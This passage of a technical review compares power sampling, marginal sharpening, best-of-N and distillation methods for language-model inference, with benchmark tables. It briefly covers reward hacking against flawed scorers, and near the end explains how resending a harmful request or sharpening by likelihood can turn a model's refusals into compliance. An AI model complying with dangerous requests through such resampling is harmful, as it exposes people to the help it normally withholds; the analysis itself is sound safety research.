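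Both changes can happen on a single problem. Suppose the correct answer has two traces with probability 0.15 each, one wrong answer has a single trace with probability 0.25, and 45 other traces with probability 0.01 each lead to 45 different wrong answers. Squaring the trace probabilities and renormalizing shifts probability away from the scattered errors, which raises the correct answer from 0.30 to 0.40 and the leading wrong answer from 0.25 to 0.56. A single sample is then more likely to be correct than before, but a majority vote over many samples is almost certain to pick the wrong answer.

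Pass@k also rises on this problem, because for independent samples it depends only on the total probability of correct completions. The high pass@k that Karan and Du found for power sampling therefore doesn't show that a vote over its samples will work. Yang and colleagues call this issue coverage mismatch. They use "coverage" to mean the spread of probability over many supporting traces, not the total probability of good completions.

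Their other diagnosis, dose mismatch, is that one exponent acts with very different force on different problems. Sharpening multiplies the odds between two completions by $e^{(\alpha-1)\Delta}$, where $\Delta$ is the difference in their log-probabilities. At $\alpha = 4$, a difference of 1 changes the odds by a factor of 20, while a difference of 10 practically eliminates the less likely completion. For exponents only slightly above 1, the power distribution's divergence from the base model is approximately

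$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\alpha \,\|\, p) \approx \frac{(\alpha-1)^2}{2}\,\mathrm{Var}_p\big(\log p(y \mid x)\big)$$

If the log-probabilities on one problem have ten times the standard deviation of those on another, the same exponent produces 100 times the divergence.

### Eight samples in place of the power distribution

The main experiment tested three models with 4 to 9 billion parameters on BigCodeBench (programming tasks), LiveAoPSBench (competition mathematics) and PHYSICS (university physics problems). For each problem, the team drew eight completions at temperature 1 and compared ways of combining them. The plain vote counted every completion equally, while the "Power" vote weighted each one by $p(y \mid x)^3$, which corresponds to $\alpha = 4$ because the samples already follow $p$. Programs have no short answer to count, so on BigCodeBench the team used a method that looks for the dominant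 response in a network of similar ones. The last column of the table shows the team's repair, SoftSat.

| Score (%) | One sample | Plain vote | Power | SoftSat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigCodeBench, Nemotron-4B | 17.5 | 24.4 | 22.5 | 24.6 |
| BigCodeBench, Qwen3.5-9B | 34.4 | 36.6 | 38.3 | 37.7 |
| BigCodeBench, Ministral-8B | 29.1 | 33.4 | 34.8 | 34.9 |
| LiveAoPSBench, Nemotron-4B | 21.5 | 34.1 | 15.7 | 33.1 |
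| LiveAoPSBench, Qwen3.5-9B | 59.2 | 64.7 | 62.9 | 64.7 |
| LiveAoPSBench, Ministral-8B | 44.2 | 50.2 | 46.4 | 51.6 |
| PHYSICS, Nemotron-4B | 18.9 | 23.9 | 16.9 | 23.6 |
| PHYSICS, Qwen3.5-9B | 69.4 | 72.9 | 71.0 | 72.8 |
| PHYSICS, Ministral-8B | 36.0 | 43.2 | 39.3 | 43.7 |

Power weighting did worse than the plain vote in seven of the nine settings, by up to 18.5 points. With Nemotron, it also did worse than a single sample on LiveAoPSBench and PHYSICS.

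These figures come from reweighting a shared pool of eight ordinary samples, not from running a power sampler. If the most likely sample leads the next by 2 in log-probability, it gets about 400 times the next one's weight, and the vote returns its answer. The procedure is then close to best-of-8 with likelihood as the score. Yang and colleagues prove that a reweighted pool gives the same answer probabilities as true power sampling once the pool is large enough. But the speed of convergence depends on the largest factor by which sharpening raises any completion's probability, and that factor is very large for long texts.

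Cheng and colleagues had already found that, with the base version of Qwen3-1.7B, votes reweighted by $p^4$ collapsed on MATH-500, while a Markov chain guided by the same score raised single-sample accuracy from 48.8% to 54.0%. Some of the 18.5-point loss may therefore come from the reweighting.

As a check, Yang and colleagues ran Power-SMC, the particle sampler, on 1,118 multi-step reasoning questions. They compared a plain vote over eight separate runs with a weighted vote over the eight final particles of one run. The two votes gave the same answer on 99.55% of the questions, and the single run was 7.4 times as fast. This supports using one run instead of eight, but it doesn't test the substitution in the main experiment, because neither method reweights ordinary samples. The questions were also easy for the model, which answered 91% correctly either way.

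Zenn and Geiping provide better evidence on real power samples. They took votes over Power-SMC outputs from the Qwen3 models and compared them with votes over low-temperature samples. Voting over the Power-SMC outputs mostly did better on MATH-500 and mostly did worse on GPQA and MMLU. Sharpening can therefore conflict with voting, depending on the benchmark.

Voting over a set of power samples still seems better than picking one of them. In *Chopthin-Consensus Power Sampling*, Ahmadi, Azizi and colleagues (2026) ran a particle sampler with an exponent of 2. In 28 of 30 comparisons, a vote over the distinct completions did at least as well as drawing one particle by weight. Their vote counts each distinct completion once, regardless of its weight or number of copies, which undoes some of the sharpening. They didn't compare this vote with one over ordinary samples.

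### A repair based on rank

SoftSat replaces a completion's log-probability with its rank among the samples for the same problem. Let $u$ be the share of samples that are no more likely than the completion. Its weight is then

$$e^{\beta g(u)}, \qquad g(u) = 1 - \left(1 - \min\left(\frac{u}{m},\, 1\right)\right)^2$$

Ranks run from 0 to 1 on every problem, so the same settings have equal strength on each one, which addresses dose mismatch. The function $g$ rises quickly for middling ranks and is flat above $m$, so no single completion can dominate the vote. Yang and colleagues used $m = 0.75$ and $\beta = 1$ throughout, rescaled the weights to average 1, and kept them between 0.75 and 17.

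With eight samples of different likelihood, these settings weight the votes very mildly. The two least likely completions count as 0.75 of a vote each and the three most likely as 1.15. These weights can break ties, but they overturn a plain vote only in a 4–3 split where the four are the least likely completions and the three are the most likely.

SoftSat beat the plain vote in five of nine settings, tied in one, and lost in three by about a point at most. Three of the gains came on BigCodeBench, where the method doesn't count answers. On the two benchmarks with final answers, it gained twice, tied once and lost three times. In the representative setting, it left the correct probability at 0.439 and the margin at 0.133, almost where they started. SoftSat avoids the damage from power weighting largely by staying close to the plain vote, which is a weaker result than the abstract's claim that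 it outperforms standard multi-sample inference.

### The sharpened answer marginal

A more direct remedy had appeared in May, when Arzhantsev, Sakhi and Chopin (2026), in *Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening*, proposed applying the exponent to the answer totals. If $z$ is a reasoning trace and $a$ is the answer that follows it, the answer marginal is

$$m(a \mid x) = \sum_z p(z \mid x)\, p(a \mid x, z)$$

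and the target distribution is $m(a \mid x)^\alpha$, divided by its sum over all answers. This sharpened answer marginal produced the 0.570 and 0.774 above.

As $\alpha$ grows, the target approaches the result of a majority vote over unlimited samples. With a finite $\alpha$, the target is softer and can still return other answers. If the marginals of 12 and 15 were swapped, the target with $\alpha = 4$ would still return 12 in 15% of cases, half as often as a single ordinary sample would.

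For a whole-number exponent $K$, the target has a convenient form. The average of a product of independent quantities is the product of their averages, so

$$m(a \mid x)^K = \mathbb{E}_{z_1,\dots,z_K}\left[\prod_{i=1}^{K} p(a \mid x, z_i)\right]$$

where the $K$ traces are independent samples from the model. In the six-completion example, each trace leads to exactly one answer, so the product is 1 when all $K$ traces agree on $a$ and 0 otherwise. A program could therefore sample from the target exactly by drawing $K$ completions, returning their answer if they all agree, and starting again if they don't. For $K = 2$, two completions agree 35.5% of the time, and when they do, the answer is 12 with probability 0.2025/0.355 = 0.570. For $K = 4$ they all agree only 5.3% of the time. With long answers such as programs, exact agreement would almost never happen.

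### Writing one answer from several traces

The practical method, marginal sharpening, pools the traces while the answer is being written:

1. Sample $K$ reasoning traces in parallel and stop each one where its final answer would begin.
2. For the next token of the answer, run the model once after each trace, with the answer so far appended.
3. Multiply the $K$ probabilities of each candidate token, renormalise, and draw one token.
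4. Append this token to a single shared answer and repeat steps 2 and 3 until the answer ends.

If one trace gives the next token "12" a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.4, with "15" as the only alternative, the products are 0.36 for "12" and 0.06 for "15". The program then writes "12" with probability 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.06) ≈ 0.86. It can improve the approximation by averaging the products from $S$ groups of $K$ traces, with more weight on groups whose traces assign a higher probability to the part of the answer already written.

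Wang, Du and colleagues had used a similar decoder in *Think in Parallel, Answer as One* (December 2025). It averages the traces' logits, which is the same as taking the $K$th root of the product before renormalising, so it pools the traces without sharpening. It raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy by 7.6 points on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench, a set of recent programming contest tasks.

Pooling probabilities lets a program gain support from several traces even when no two sampled programs would match. A trace most likely to lead to a loop still assigns some probability to a recursive version, and pooling counts that probability, while a vote over exact program texts discards it.

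The identity averages over all possible groups of traces, but one of the decoder's two approximations is to use only a few groups. The experiments used at most eight, and sometimes only one. When the traces in a single group disagree, the result depends on how much probability each trace gives the other answers. Suppose two traces each give 12 a probability of 0.9, a third gives 15 a probability of 0.999, and the remaining probability in each case goes to the other answer. Multiplying across the traces gives 0.00081 for 12 and 0.00999 for 15, so the decoder writes "15" 92% of the time even though two of the three traces favour 12.

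The exact probability of a token also depends on how strongly the traces agree about everything that could follow it, much like the look-ahead factor $\zeta$ in power sampling. The decoder's other approximation is to treat this factor as the same for every candidate token. Arzhantsev and colleagues tested this shortcut on LiveCodeBench with Qwen3-8B by adding a particle method that corrects for it. Both versions produced usable code on 62 problems. The two programs were identical on 41 of these, differed only in details such as variable names on 15, and used the same logic on the other six. The shortcut seems harmless for code, at least in this test, which didn't examine the effect of using few groups.

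### Results on mathematics and code

The experiments compared four methods on Qwen3 models that write a reasoning trace before answering, with a limit of 8,192 tokens. Power sampling used Karan and Du's Markov chain with its default settings. The vote used 32 samples, and the marginal sharpening results below used eight groups of four traces. HumanEval+ has the same programming problems as HumanEval but stricter tests.

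| Accuracy (%) | MATH-500 | HumanEval+ | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, ordinary sampling | 80.6 | 72.2 | 22.7 |
| Power sampling | 76.2 | 71.3 | 23.4 |
| Majority vote | 92.0 | 75.6 | 22.9 |
| Marginal sharpening | 90.4 | 76.2 | 26.9 |
| Qwen3-4B, ordinary sampling | 70.9 | 84.3 | 26.6 |
| Power sampling | 69.4 or 64.8 | 89.0 | 30.3 |
| Majority vote | 84.8 | 88.4 | 27.4 |
| Marginal sharpening | 84.2 | 91.5 | 30.9 |
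| Qwen3-8B, ordinary sampling | 84.5 | 84.0 | 29.6 |
| Majority vote | 93.2 | 85.4 | 30.9 |
| Marginal sharpening | 92.8 | 86.0 | 34.9 |

On MATH-500, majority voting beat marginal sharpening with all three models, by 0.4 to 1.6 points. Power sampling scored below ordinary sampling with both models that completed the test. For Qwen3-4B, the paper reports power sampling at 69.4% in its main table and 64.8% in its appendix, both below the 70.9% for ordinary sampling. Ahmadi and colleagues found the same ordering for Qwen3-4B with a particle sampler, which scored 79.0% on MATH-500 against 82.0% for ordinary sampling.

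Marginal sharpening did best on code, and its lead over the vote was largest on LiveCodeBench. The vote is a weak baseline for code because it treats two programs that differ in any detail as different answers. Ahmadi and colleagues instead grouped programs by their behaviour on test inputs, and voting over such groups would have been a fairer comparison. Power sampling also came within a point of marginal sharpening on LiveCodeBench with Qwen3-4B.

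Part of the benefit of many traces may be that some of them finish within the token limit. With Qwen3-4B and a limit of 2,048 tokens, ordinary sampling solved 20.7% of HumanEval+ and marginal sharpening solved 51.2%, a gain of about 30 points. At 8,192 tokens, the gain was 7 points. How 32 traces were divided into groups mattered little. At the longest limit, the four arrangements tested with Qwen3-4B scored between 83.4% and 84.2% on MATH-500, although their nominal exponents ranged from 4 to 32.

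On HumanEval+ with Qwen3-4B, marginal sharpening took 3 minutes per problem at the longest limit, compared with 115 minutes for Karan and Du's chain. With Qwen3-8B, the chain needed more than four hours per prompt, and the team abandoned the run.

### Separate exponents for traces and answers

A successor published in October sharpens both the traces and the answers, but by different amounts. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled Marginal Sharpening for Training-Free Inference-Time Scaling*, raise each trace's probability to an exponent $\alpha_Z$, compute the resulting answer marginals, and raise those to a second exponent $\alpha_A$. They argue that mildly sharpening the traces removes poor reasoning while keeping enough variety for different traces to support the same answer.

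The first exponent, $\alpha_Z$, has to stay small. In the six-completion example, once it exceeds $\log_2 3 \approx 1.58$, the single trace for 15 outweighs the three for 12, and sharpening the answers afterwards makes the error worse. The main experiments used exponents from 1.001 to 1.25 for traces and from 1.5 to 8 for answers.

The method grows 16 traces with a particle sampler and generates 32 candidate answers from them. It then averages each complete answer's probability over all 16 traces and samples one candidate, weighted by that average raised to the power $\alpha_A - 1$. Scoring complete answers avoids the local shortcut in marginal sharpening.

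The method had the highest accuracy in all 12 combinations of three models and four benchmarks, by 0.3 to 10.1 points. But its exponent varied between models and benchmarks, while marginal sharpening always used an exponent of 4. Of the two older approaches, Power-SMC was more accurate than marginal sharpening on MATH-500 with every model, by 0.7 to 2 points, and marginal sharpening was more accurate in all nine comparisons on GPQA, HumanEval and AIME. With Qwen3-4B on MATH-500, marginal sharpening gave no gain over ordinary sampling, though it had gained 13 points in Arzhantsev and colleagues' tests, so the benefit evidently depends on details of the set-up.

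A breakdown for Qwen3-8B on 60 AIME problems shows where the improvement came from.

| Method | $\alpha_Z$ | $\alpha_A$ | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | – | – | 55.6 |
| Separate answer stage, no sharpening | 1 | 1 | 67.8 |
| Traces sharpened | 1.005 | 1 | 72.8 |
| Answers sharpened | 1 | 4 | 77.2 |
| Both sharpened | 1.005 | 4 | 74.4 |
| Both sharpened, traces in eight separate groups | 1.005 | 4 | 77.2 |

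More than half of the 21.7-point gain came without any sharpening. The new method reserves some tokens for the answer and makes the model give one when its reasoning reaches the length limit, which ordinary sampling and Power-SMC did not do. Sharpening the answers added another 9.4 points, and sharpening the traces as well brought no further gain, even in the best version.

The full method took 875 seconds per AIME problem, compared with 261 for ordinary sampling and 2,855 for marginal sharpening with twice as many traces. Wang and colleagues didn't include a majority vote among their baselines. AIME answers are whole numbers, so matching answers are easy to count. A vote over the same 32 candidates would have taken almost no extra computation and would have shown whether weighting them by probability improves on counting them.

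## One description for all the methods, and its relation to alignment training

Power sampling, marginal sharpening and nearly every other method so far follow one pattern. Each chooses what to reweight, multiplies each base probability by a weight, approximates the resulting distribution with some sampler, and turns the samples into one output by some rule. If $w$ is the weight, the target is

$$q(y) = \frac{p(y)\,w(y)}{\sum_{y'} p(y')\,w(y')}$$

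In 2024, Gui and colleagues used a narrower version in which the weight is a non-decreasing function of the reward. It covers best-of-N and reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, but not power sampling or plain voting, which use no reward. The table below uses the broader version, where $u$ is the quantile of a completion's score, $m$ is the answer marginal, and $z_t$ is the sum that normalises low-temperature probabilities at position $t$.

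| Method | Reweights | Weight | Sampler | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | completions | $u^{N-1}$ | independent samples | highest score |
| Soft best-of-N | completions | $e^{r/\beta}$ | independent samples | random draw by weight |
| Pessimistic selection | completions | $\max(0, r-\lambda)$ | independent samples | first one accepted |
| QAlign | completions | $e^{r/\beta}$ | Markov chain | vote, or most central text |
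| Twisted SMC | completions | $e^{r/\beta}$ | particles | random draw by weight |
| Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty | completions | $e^{r/\beta}$ | trained model | one completion |
| Low temperature | completions | $p^{\alpha-1}/\prod_t z_t$ | token by token | one completion |
| Power sampling | completions | $p^{\alpha-1}$ | Markov chain, particles or look-ahead | one completion |
| Self-consistency | answers | $m^{\alpha-1}$ as $\alpha \to \infty$ | independent samples | most frequent answer |
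| Weighted voting | answers | average score of the answer's traces | independent samples | largest total |
| Marginal sharpening | answers | $m^{\alpha-1}$ | parallel traces | one answer |
| Decoupled marginal sharpening | traces, then answers | $p^{\alpha_Z-1}$, then $m^{\alpha_A-1}$ | particles | one answer |

Several of these weights can be written as the exponential of a reward divided by $\beta$. Since $u^{N-1} = e^{(N-1)\log u}$, best-of-N with continuous scores is a tilted distribution with reward $\log u$ and $1/\beta = N-1$. Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2025) point out in *InfAlign* that training with this reward recovers the usual objective for imitating best-of-N. Power sampling uses the reward $\log p$, with $1/\beta = \alpha - 1$, and marginal sharpening uses $\log m$.

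Self-Refine and universal self-consistency have no row in the table. In both, the model reads its own earlier outputs before it writes a new one or chooses among them, and no simple weight on $p$ describes the result.

### Targets that combine likelihood and reward

Tomihari and Sato (2026), in *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation*, draw out what this means for training. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty would lead to the power distribution if the reward were the base model's own log-probability. An outside reward can simply be added. Maximising

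$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}\big[r(y) + \beta(\alpha-1)\log p(y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$$

gives the target

$$q(y) \propto p(y)^\alpha\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Setting $\alpha = 1$ gives the ordinary tilted distribution, and a very large $\beta$ gives the power distribution. *Sampling for Quality* (2026) describes a particle method for such targets and a variant that applies the reward weight to low-temperature sampling. The two targets differ by the factors $z_t$, so they are not interchangeable.

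A team at Mitsubishi Electric Research Laboratories built and calibrated this target in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*. Their sampler is soft best-of-N with the weights $p(y)^{\alpha-1}e^{r(y)/\beta}$. Either $\alpha$ or $1/\beta$ can be negative, in which case a negative $\alpha$ favours unlikely completions and a negative $1/\beta$ favours completions with low scores.

The team tunes the settings on 200 prompts with known answers. They draw a pool of completions for each prompt and use gradient ascent to raise the expected true reward of the returned completion. HedgeTune is essentially the special case with $\alpha$ fixed at 1 and no negative weight on the score.

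In the six-completion example, calibration would lower $\alpha$, the exponent on the likelihood. With the best $\beta$ in each case, accuracy is 0.454 at $\alpha = 2$, 0.494 at $\alpha = 1$ and 0.515 at $\alpha = 0$, where the base probabilities no longer matter. An exponent of zero makes sense only for a short list of candidates, because over all the texts a real model can produce, it would give a string of random tokens the same weight as a sentence.

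The team's test of reward hacking used such a short list. LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that reads images and text, answered science questions with two to five options, so a program could sample the target exactly. The team paired it with an artificial reward model whose error rate they could set, and evaluated the calibrated settings on 4,041 further questions. One sample from LLaVA was right 63.4% of the time, and greedy decoding 66.1%. Following the reward model alone gave the reward model's own accuracy, however low.

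The calibrated combination generally did better than either source alone. As the reward model got worse, its weight shrank, and the combination's accuracy fell to roughly that of LLaVA by itself. Once the reward model was right less than 40% of the time, which is about the level of guessing, the best weight was negative and accuracy rose again, because a scorer that is usually wrong helps to rule options out.

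This cleanly demonstrates calibration on an easy form of reward hacking. The errors came at a set rate over at most five options. The sampler had no large space of long texts to search, so the test doesn't cover the rare, badly overrated completions that ruin best-of-N at large $N$.

A second experiment used four small language models as scorers. One of them wrote up to 200 solutions to each GSM8K problem, and all four scored each solution by its average log-probability per token. The table gives accuracy averaged over pool sizes from 20 to 200. Its best-of-N column gives the result for whichever scorer did best.

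| Accuracy (%), by the model that wrote the solutions | One sample | Best-of-N | Calibrated, random draw | Calibrated, top score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 43.7 | 59.4 | 60.1 | 62.8 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 44.1 | 63.2 | 64.2 | 66.0 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 63.6 | 75.5 | 76.1 | 76.9 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.5 | 84.5 | 83.9 | 84.3 |

Calibration adds at most 3.4 points to best-of-N. When Gemma or Qwen2 wrote the solutions, Phi's score received by far the largest weight, so the method was mostly using a stronger model to select among a weaker one's solutions. A single sample from Phi scores higher than every result in the three rows above it.

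The team also worked out how much extra scorers can help in a simplified case. Suppose $k$ equally good scorers judge between two answers. Each one's evidence for the correct answer has mean 1 and variance $\sigma^2$ across questions, and any two scorers have correlation $\eta$. With $\Phi$ for the cumulative normal distribution, the combined judgement is right with probability

$$\Phi\left(\sqrt{\frac{k}{\sigma^2\,(1+\eta(k-1))}}\right)$$

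With $\sigma^2 = 4$, one scorer is right 69% of the time, and ten independent scorers together are right 94% of the time. If the scorers' errors have a correlation of 0.5, ten of them reach 75%, and adding more cannot raise accuracy above 76%. A base model's likelihood and a reward model trained on similar text may well share errors, which would limit the gain from the combined target.

### Where the common description strains

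The output rule can matter more than the target. In the six-completion example with $\beta = 1$, one draw from the tilted distribution is right 47.6% of the time, a vote over very many draws is almost always right, and the highest-scoring of those draws is almost always wrong.

Voting fits the table worst because it chooses an answer from a set of completions, and its row describes only the limit of infinitely many samples. In the example, a vote over three samples gives almost the same answer probabilities as sharpening the marginals with an exponent of 1.35. A vote over a hundred samples returns 12 about as often as sharpening with an exponent of 8 would. The effective exponent depends on $N$ and on the marginals, so nobody sets it directly. Arzhantsev and colleagues fixed the exponent in advance, which makes self-consistency an objective for the sampler instead of a rule applied after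 sampling.

In best-of-N, a completion's weight also depends on what else the model can write. Exponential tilting changes the odds between C1 and W1 by the same factor regardless of the other completions. In best-of-3, that factor would fall from 7.3 to 6.1 if V2's score dropped from 2 to 0, even with C1 and W1 unchanged. Changing the base model also changes the factor, because it moves every quantile.

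In practice, samplers also only approximate their target distributions. If Talwar and colleagues are right, power samplers give usable answers from a base model partly because they don't sample exactly from the target. The table would still list the correct target, but that target wouldn't fully explain the accuracy.

### Sharpening and estimation as rival framings

*Self-Improvement in Language Models* (2024) addresses why models sometimes improve by training on their own outputs, with no new information from outside. It proposes that models can recognise good responses more easily than they can produce them. The paper defines a self-reward, computed from the model itself, and calls any process that shifts the model towards responses with higher self-reward "sharpening". Greedy decoding and low-temperature sampling approximate sharpening with little computation, while self-training moves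 the computation from inference to training.

Tomihari and Sato restate the formal criterion with log-probability as the self-reward. A new model is $(\epsilon, \delta)$-sharpened if, on at least a fraction $1-\epsilon$ of prompts, it returns one of the base model's most probable completions with probability at least $1-\delta$. In the six-completion example, a perfectly sharpened model would always return W1, which is wrong, whereas a model sharpened with the answer marginal as the self-reward would always return 12. This framing explains how a model could improve without outside information, but whether it does depends on the choice of self-reward.

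As a control, Tomihari and Sato applied power sampling to a model with random weights. Average log-probability per token rose from −13.4 to −12.4, but accuracy on MATH-500 stayed at zero. They also gave the trained model's completions artificial rewards, varying how closely the rewards followed the model's likelihood. The gain from power sampling grew roughly in proportion to the covariance between reward and likelihood, which matches the formula that Zenn and Geiping also derived.

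The other framing treats inference as statistical estimation. In Puri and colleagues' version, the language model describes how a solution unfolds, and the process reward model supplies a noisy observation at each step. *Adaptive Inference Scaling via Monte Carlo Sampling* describes a reward-weighted posterior and uses it to derive how to select a response and how much computation to give each prompt. On mathematics benchmarks, its methods outperformed the baselines and used more computation on harder prompts.

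Voting fits this view better than it fits the table, because statistics already separates a belief from the decision based on it. If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the best decision is to choose the answer with the largest posterior probability, and a vote over posterior samples estimates that answer. But if the posterior is based on a flawed reward, the best decision under it can still be wrong.

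Halder and Pehlevan (2026) solved a small case of this kind exactly in *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge*. Their model is a Bayesian linear regression that predicts a number. A judge scores predictions higher the closer they are to its own estimate, and the program picks one of $k$ samples by soft best-of-N. As $k$ grows, the error falls steadily if the judge is good, but falls and then rises if the judge is bad. For a fixed $k$, there is also a best selection temperature. They also found a best $k$ and temperature in tests on GSM8K with two language models and separate judges.

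In the solved case, an accurate judge is generally not the best one to tilt by, because a soft tilt is a compromise with the base model even when the reward is perfect. Suppose the model's predictions follow a normal distribution with mean 8 and variance 1, and the truth is 10. With many samples and weights of $e^{-(y-c)^2/2}$ for a judge centred on $c$, the selected predictions have mean $(8+c)/2$ and variance 0.5. An accurate judge, with $c = 10$, moves the mean only to 9, for an average squared error of 1.5. A judge centred on 12 moves the mean to 10 and cuts the error to 0.5. With hard selection, the accurate judge would do better, because the output would land on the judge's own estimate.

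### Training the effect into the weights

Developers can also train a model to match a target distribution. The trained model then needs only one generation to produce the kind of output the sampler does, so developers spend the extra compute once, during training, instead of on every prompt.

Gui and colleagues did this for best-of-N with a method called BoNBoN. The simplest approach is to sample $n$ completions per prompt and train the model to imitate the winners. In theory this leads to the best-of-N distribution, but it wastes the other samples, and in their tests it barely improved the model. They therefore used the worst completion too. For an exact best-of-N model, the log-probability of the winner, measured relative to the base model, exceeds that of the loser on average by

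$$(n-1)\left(1 + \tfrac12 + \dots + \tfrac1{n-1}\right)$$

For $n = 8$ this is about 18.1. Training pushes the gap towards this fixed value, so there is no penalty strength to tune. Used alone, this objective lets the model widen the gap by making both completions less likely, and in practice the lost probability went to very long responses. BoNBoN adds the imitation objective to keep the winning completions likely.

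The tests used a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on dialogue and summarisation. BoNBoN reached higher win rates for a given change in response length than DPO and a related method did. At similar win rates, those methods nearly doubled the average length, an increase that was not apparent from the estimated KL divergence. The same reward model labelled the training data and scored the results, so the experiment measures how well training can imitate best-of-N but does not test for overoptimisation.

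For power sampling, Tomihari and Sato ran Karan and Du's chain on 500 MATH problems, stored the outputs and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B on them.

| Accuracy on MATH-500 (%) | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.25 | Power sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 50.8 | 68.3 | 71.4 |
| Distilled model | 64.3 | 72.2 | – |

At low temperature, the distilled model matches power sampling with a fraction of the compute per prompt. But power sampling was a weak baseline here, since picking the most likely of four low-temperature samples from the original model gave 75.6% without training or a Markov chain.

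*Sharpen Without Search* (October 2026) avoids a stored dataset. The model in training writes 16 candidates in parallel, a frozen copy of the original model scores them under the power distribution, and the model trains on its own candidates, weighted by those scores. On 250 MATH-500 problems, the paper reports that the untrained model scored 66.8% with a single answer and 79.2% with the 16-candidate sampler. The trained model scored 78.4% with a single answer, 94% of the sampler's gain. Running the sampler on the trained model added only 1.6 points.

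The team also compared power distillation with GRPO, starting both from Qwen3-8B-Base and giving each 300 steps and 9,600 sampled answers. Power distillation, which used no correctness labels, scored 3.8 points higher on MATH-500, 4.0 on GSM8K and 5.4 on AIME. Each lead is between one and two standard errors. GRPO got no training signal from 39% of its groups because every answer in them earned the same reward, and both runs were far smaller than published GRPO runs. The result suggests that sharpening is a useful first step that takes little compute, but it does not suggest that correctness labels are unnecessary.

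These results do not show that the student matched the power distribution. The absorbed exponent of about 2, half the target, was the highest in a series of runs. It fell as low as 1.19 when a second loss term kept the student's token probabilities near the teacher's low-temperature ones. The highest figure also holds only on text that the student wrote, and it was 1.21 on text from the original model.

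### Training for the sampler that users will run

A developer who plans to use best-of-N after training should train differently. Suppose model A always writes responses at the 80th percentile of quality, while model B writes at the 100th percentile half the time and at the 40th the other half. A is better on single responses, averaging 80 to B's 70. If somebody picks the best of four responses, B averages 96 and A still averages 80. If they pick the worst of four, B averages 44 and A again averages 80.

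The worst-of-four case is a safety concern, because a user can resend a harmful request until the model complies. Balashankar and colleagues address both cases. They prove that for any inference-time procedure, the best model to train is the solution of ordinary reinforcement learning with a KL penalty and a suitably transformed reward. Their practical method has three steps:

1. Replace each score by its quantile $u$ among 100 samples from the starting model for the same prompt.
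2. Transform the quantile. For best-of-4 they use $e^{10u}$, which makes differences among the top responses count most. For worst-of-4 they use $-e^{-10u}$, which punishes the lowest responses heavily.
3. Run ordinary reinforcement learning with the transformed reward.

Because step 2 uses quantiles, the win rate and the KL divergence depend only on the transformation when scores are continuous, so the team could compare candidate transformations on a toy problem before training anything. With Google's PaLM-2 S, the method raised best-of-4 win rates over the strongest competing method by up to 3% on helpfulness and 8% on summarisation, and worst-of-4 win rates on harmlessness by up to 5%. The judge was a larger model whose choices matched human preferences about 77% of the time, so people could judge improvements of a few points differently.

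### Equal targets and unequal behaviour

Training and sampling can have the same target distribution and still produce different systems. Reinforcement learning with log-probability as the reward minimises $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi_\alpha)$, where $q$ is the trained model and $\pi_\alpha$ is the power distribution, while distillation minimises $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\alpha\,\|\,q)$. Both divergences are zero when $q$ equals $\pi_\alpha$. A model that can't match $\pi_\alpha$ exactly tends to drop some kinds of output when trained by reinforcement learning and to spread its probability over too many when trained by distillation.

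Training also changes a model's outputs on prompts outside the training set. After power distillation on mathematics alone, four models gained 3.5 to 5.3 points on the HumanEval programming problems. A sampler changes only the outputs that someone uses it to generate. That makes it easy to adjust or switch off, but a developer who releases a model's weights can't make users run the sampler that kept its outputs acceptable.

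For alignment, the choice of weight matters more than the algorithm that applies it. *Connections between reinforcement learning with feedback, test-time scaling, and diffusion guidance* (Jiao, Chen and Li, 2025) shows that learning from human preferences and learning from a model's own certainty have the same solution, for matching penalty strengths, if the base model's distribution is already proportional to $e^{r}$. This result assumes that the reward $r$ is accurate and uses a slightly modified certainty measure. Soft best-of-N also converges to this solution as the number of samples grows without limit.

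That condition is very demanding. If people prefer one response to another with odds of 3 to 1, the base model must already produce the preferred response three times as often as the other. In the six-completion example, the reward model gives C1 odds of 2.7 to 1 over W1, yet $p$ produces W1 twice as often as C1. Where the condition fails, sharpening by likelihood favours text that was common in training, whether or not it is honest or harmless.

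Power sampling can even make a model's less common behaviour the more common one. Suppose a model refuses a dangerous request 70% of the time, in 70 different wordings with probability 1% each, and complies in three wordings with probability 10% each. Power sampling with $\alpha = 2$ raises compliance from 30% to 81%. Many models refuse in stock phrases, and sharpening would then favour refusal, so the effect needs to be measured for each model. Most of the evidence on power sampling comes from mathematics, code and science questions. For the combined target, the Mitsubishi team lists jailbreaks, hallucination and toxicity as future work.

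A reward can express such preferences, but selection can only choose among responses the base model already produces. If an acceptable response has a probability of one in a million, best-of-1,000 returns it at most 0.1% of the time, however good the scorer. Training starts from the same samples but can compound its gains. If a model learned its own best-of-2 distribution perfectly, and this training were repeated on each new model, ten rounds would be equivalent to best-of-1,024 while using only two samples per prompt in each round. Errors in the reward model would compound in the same way.
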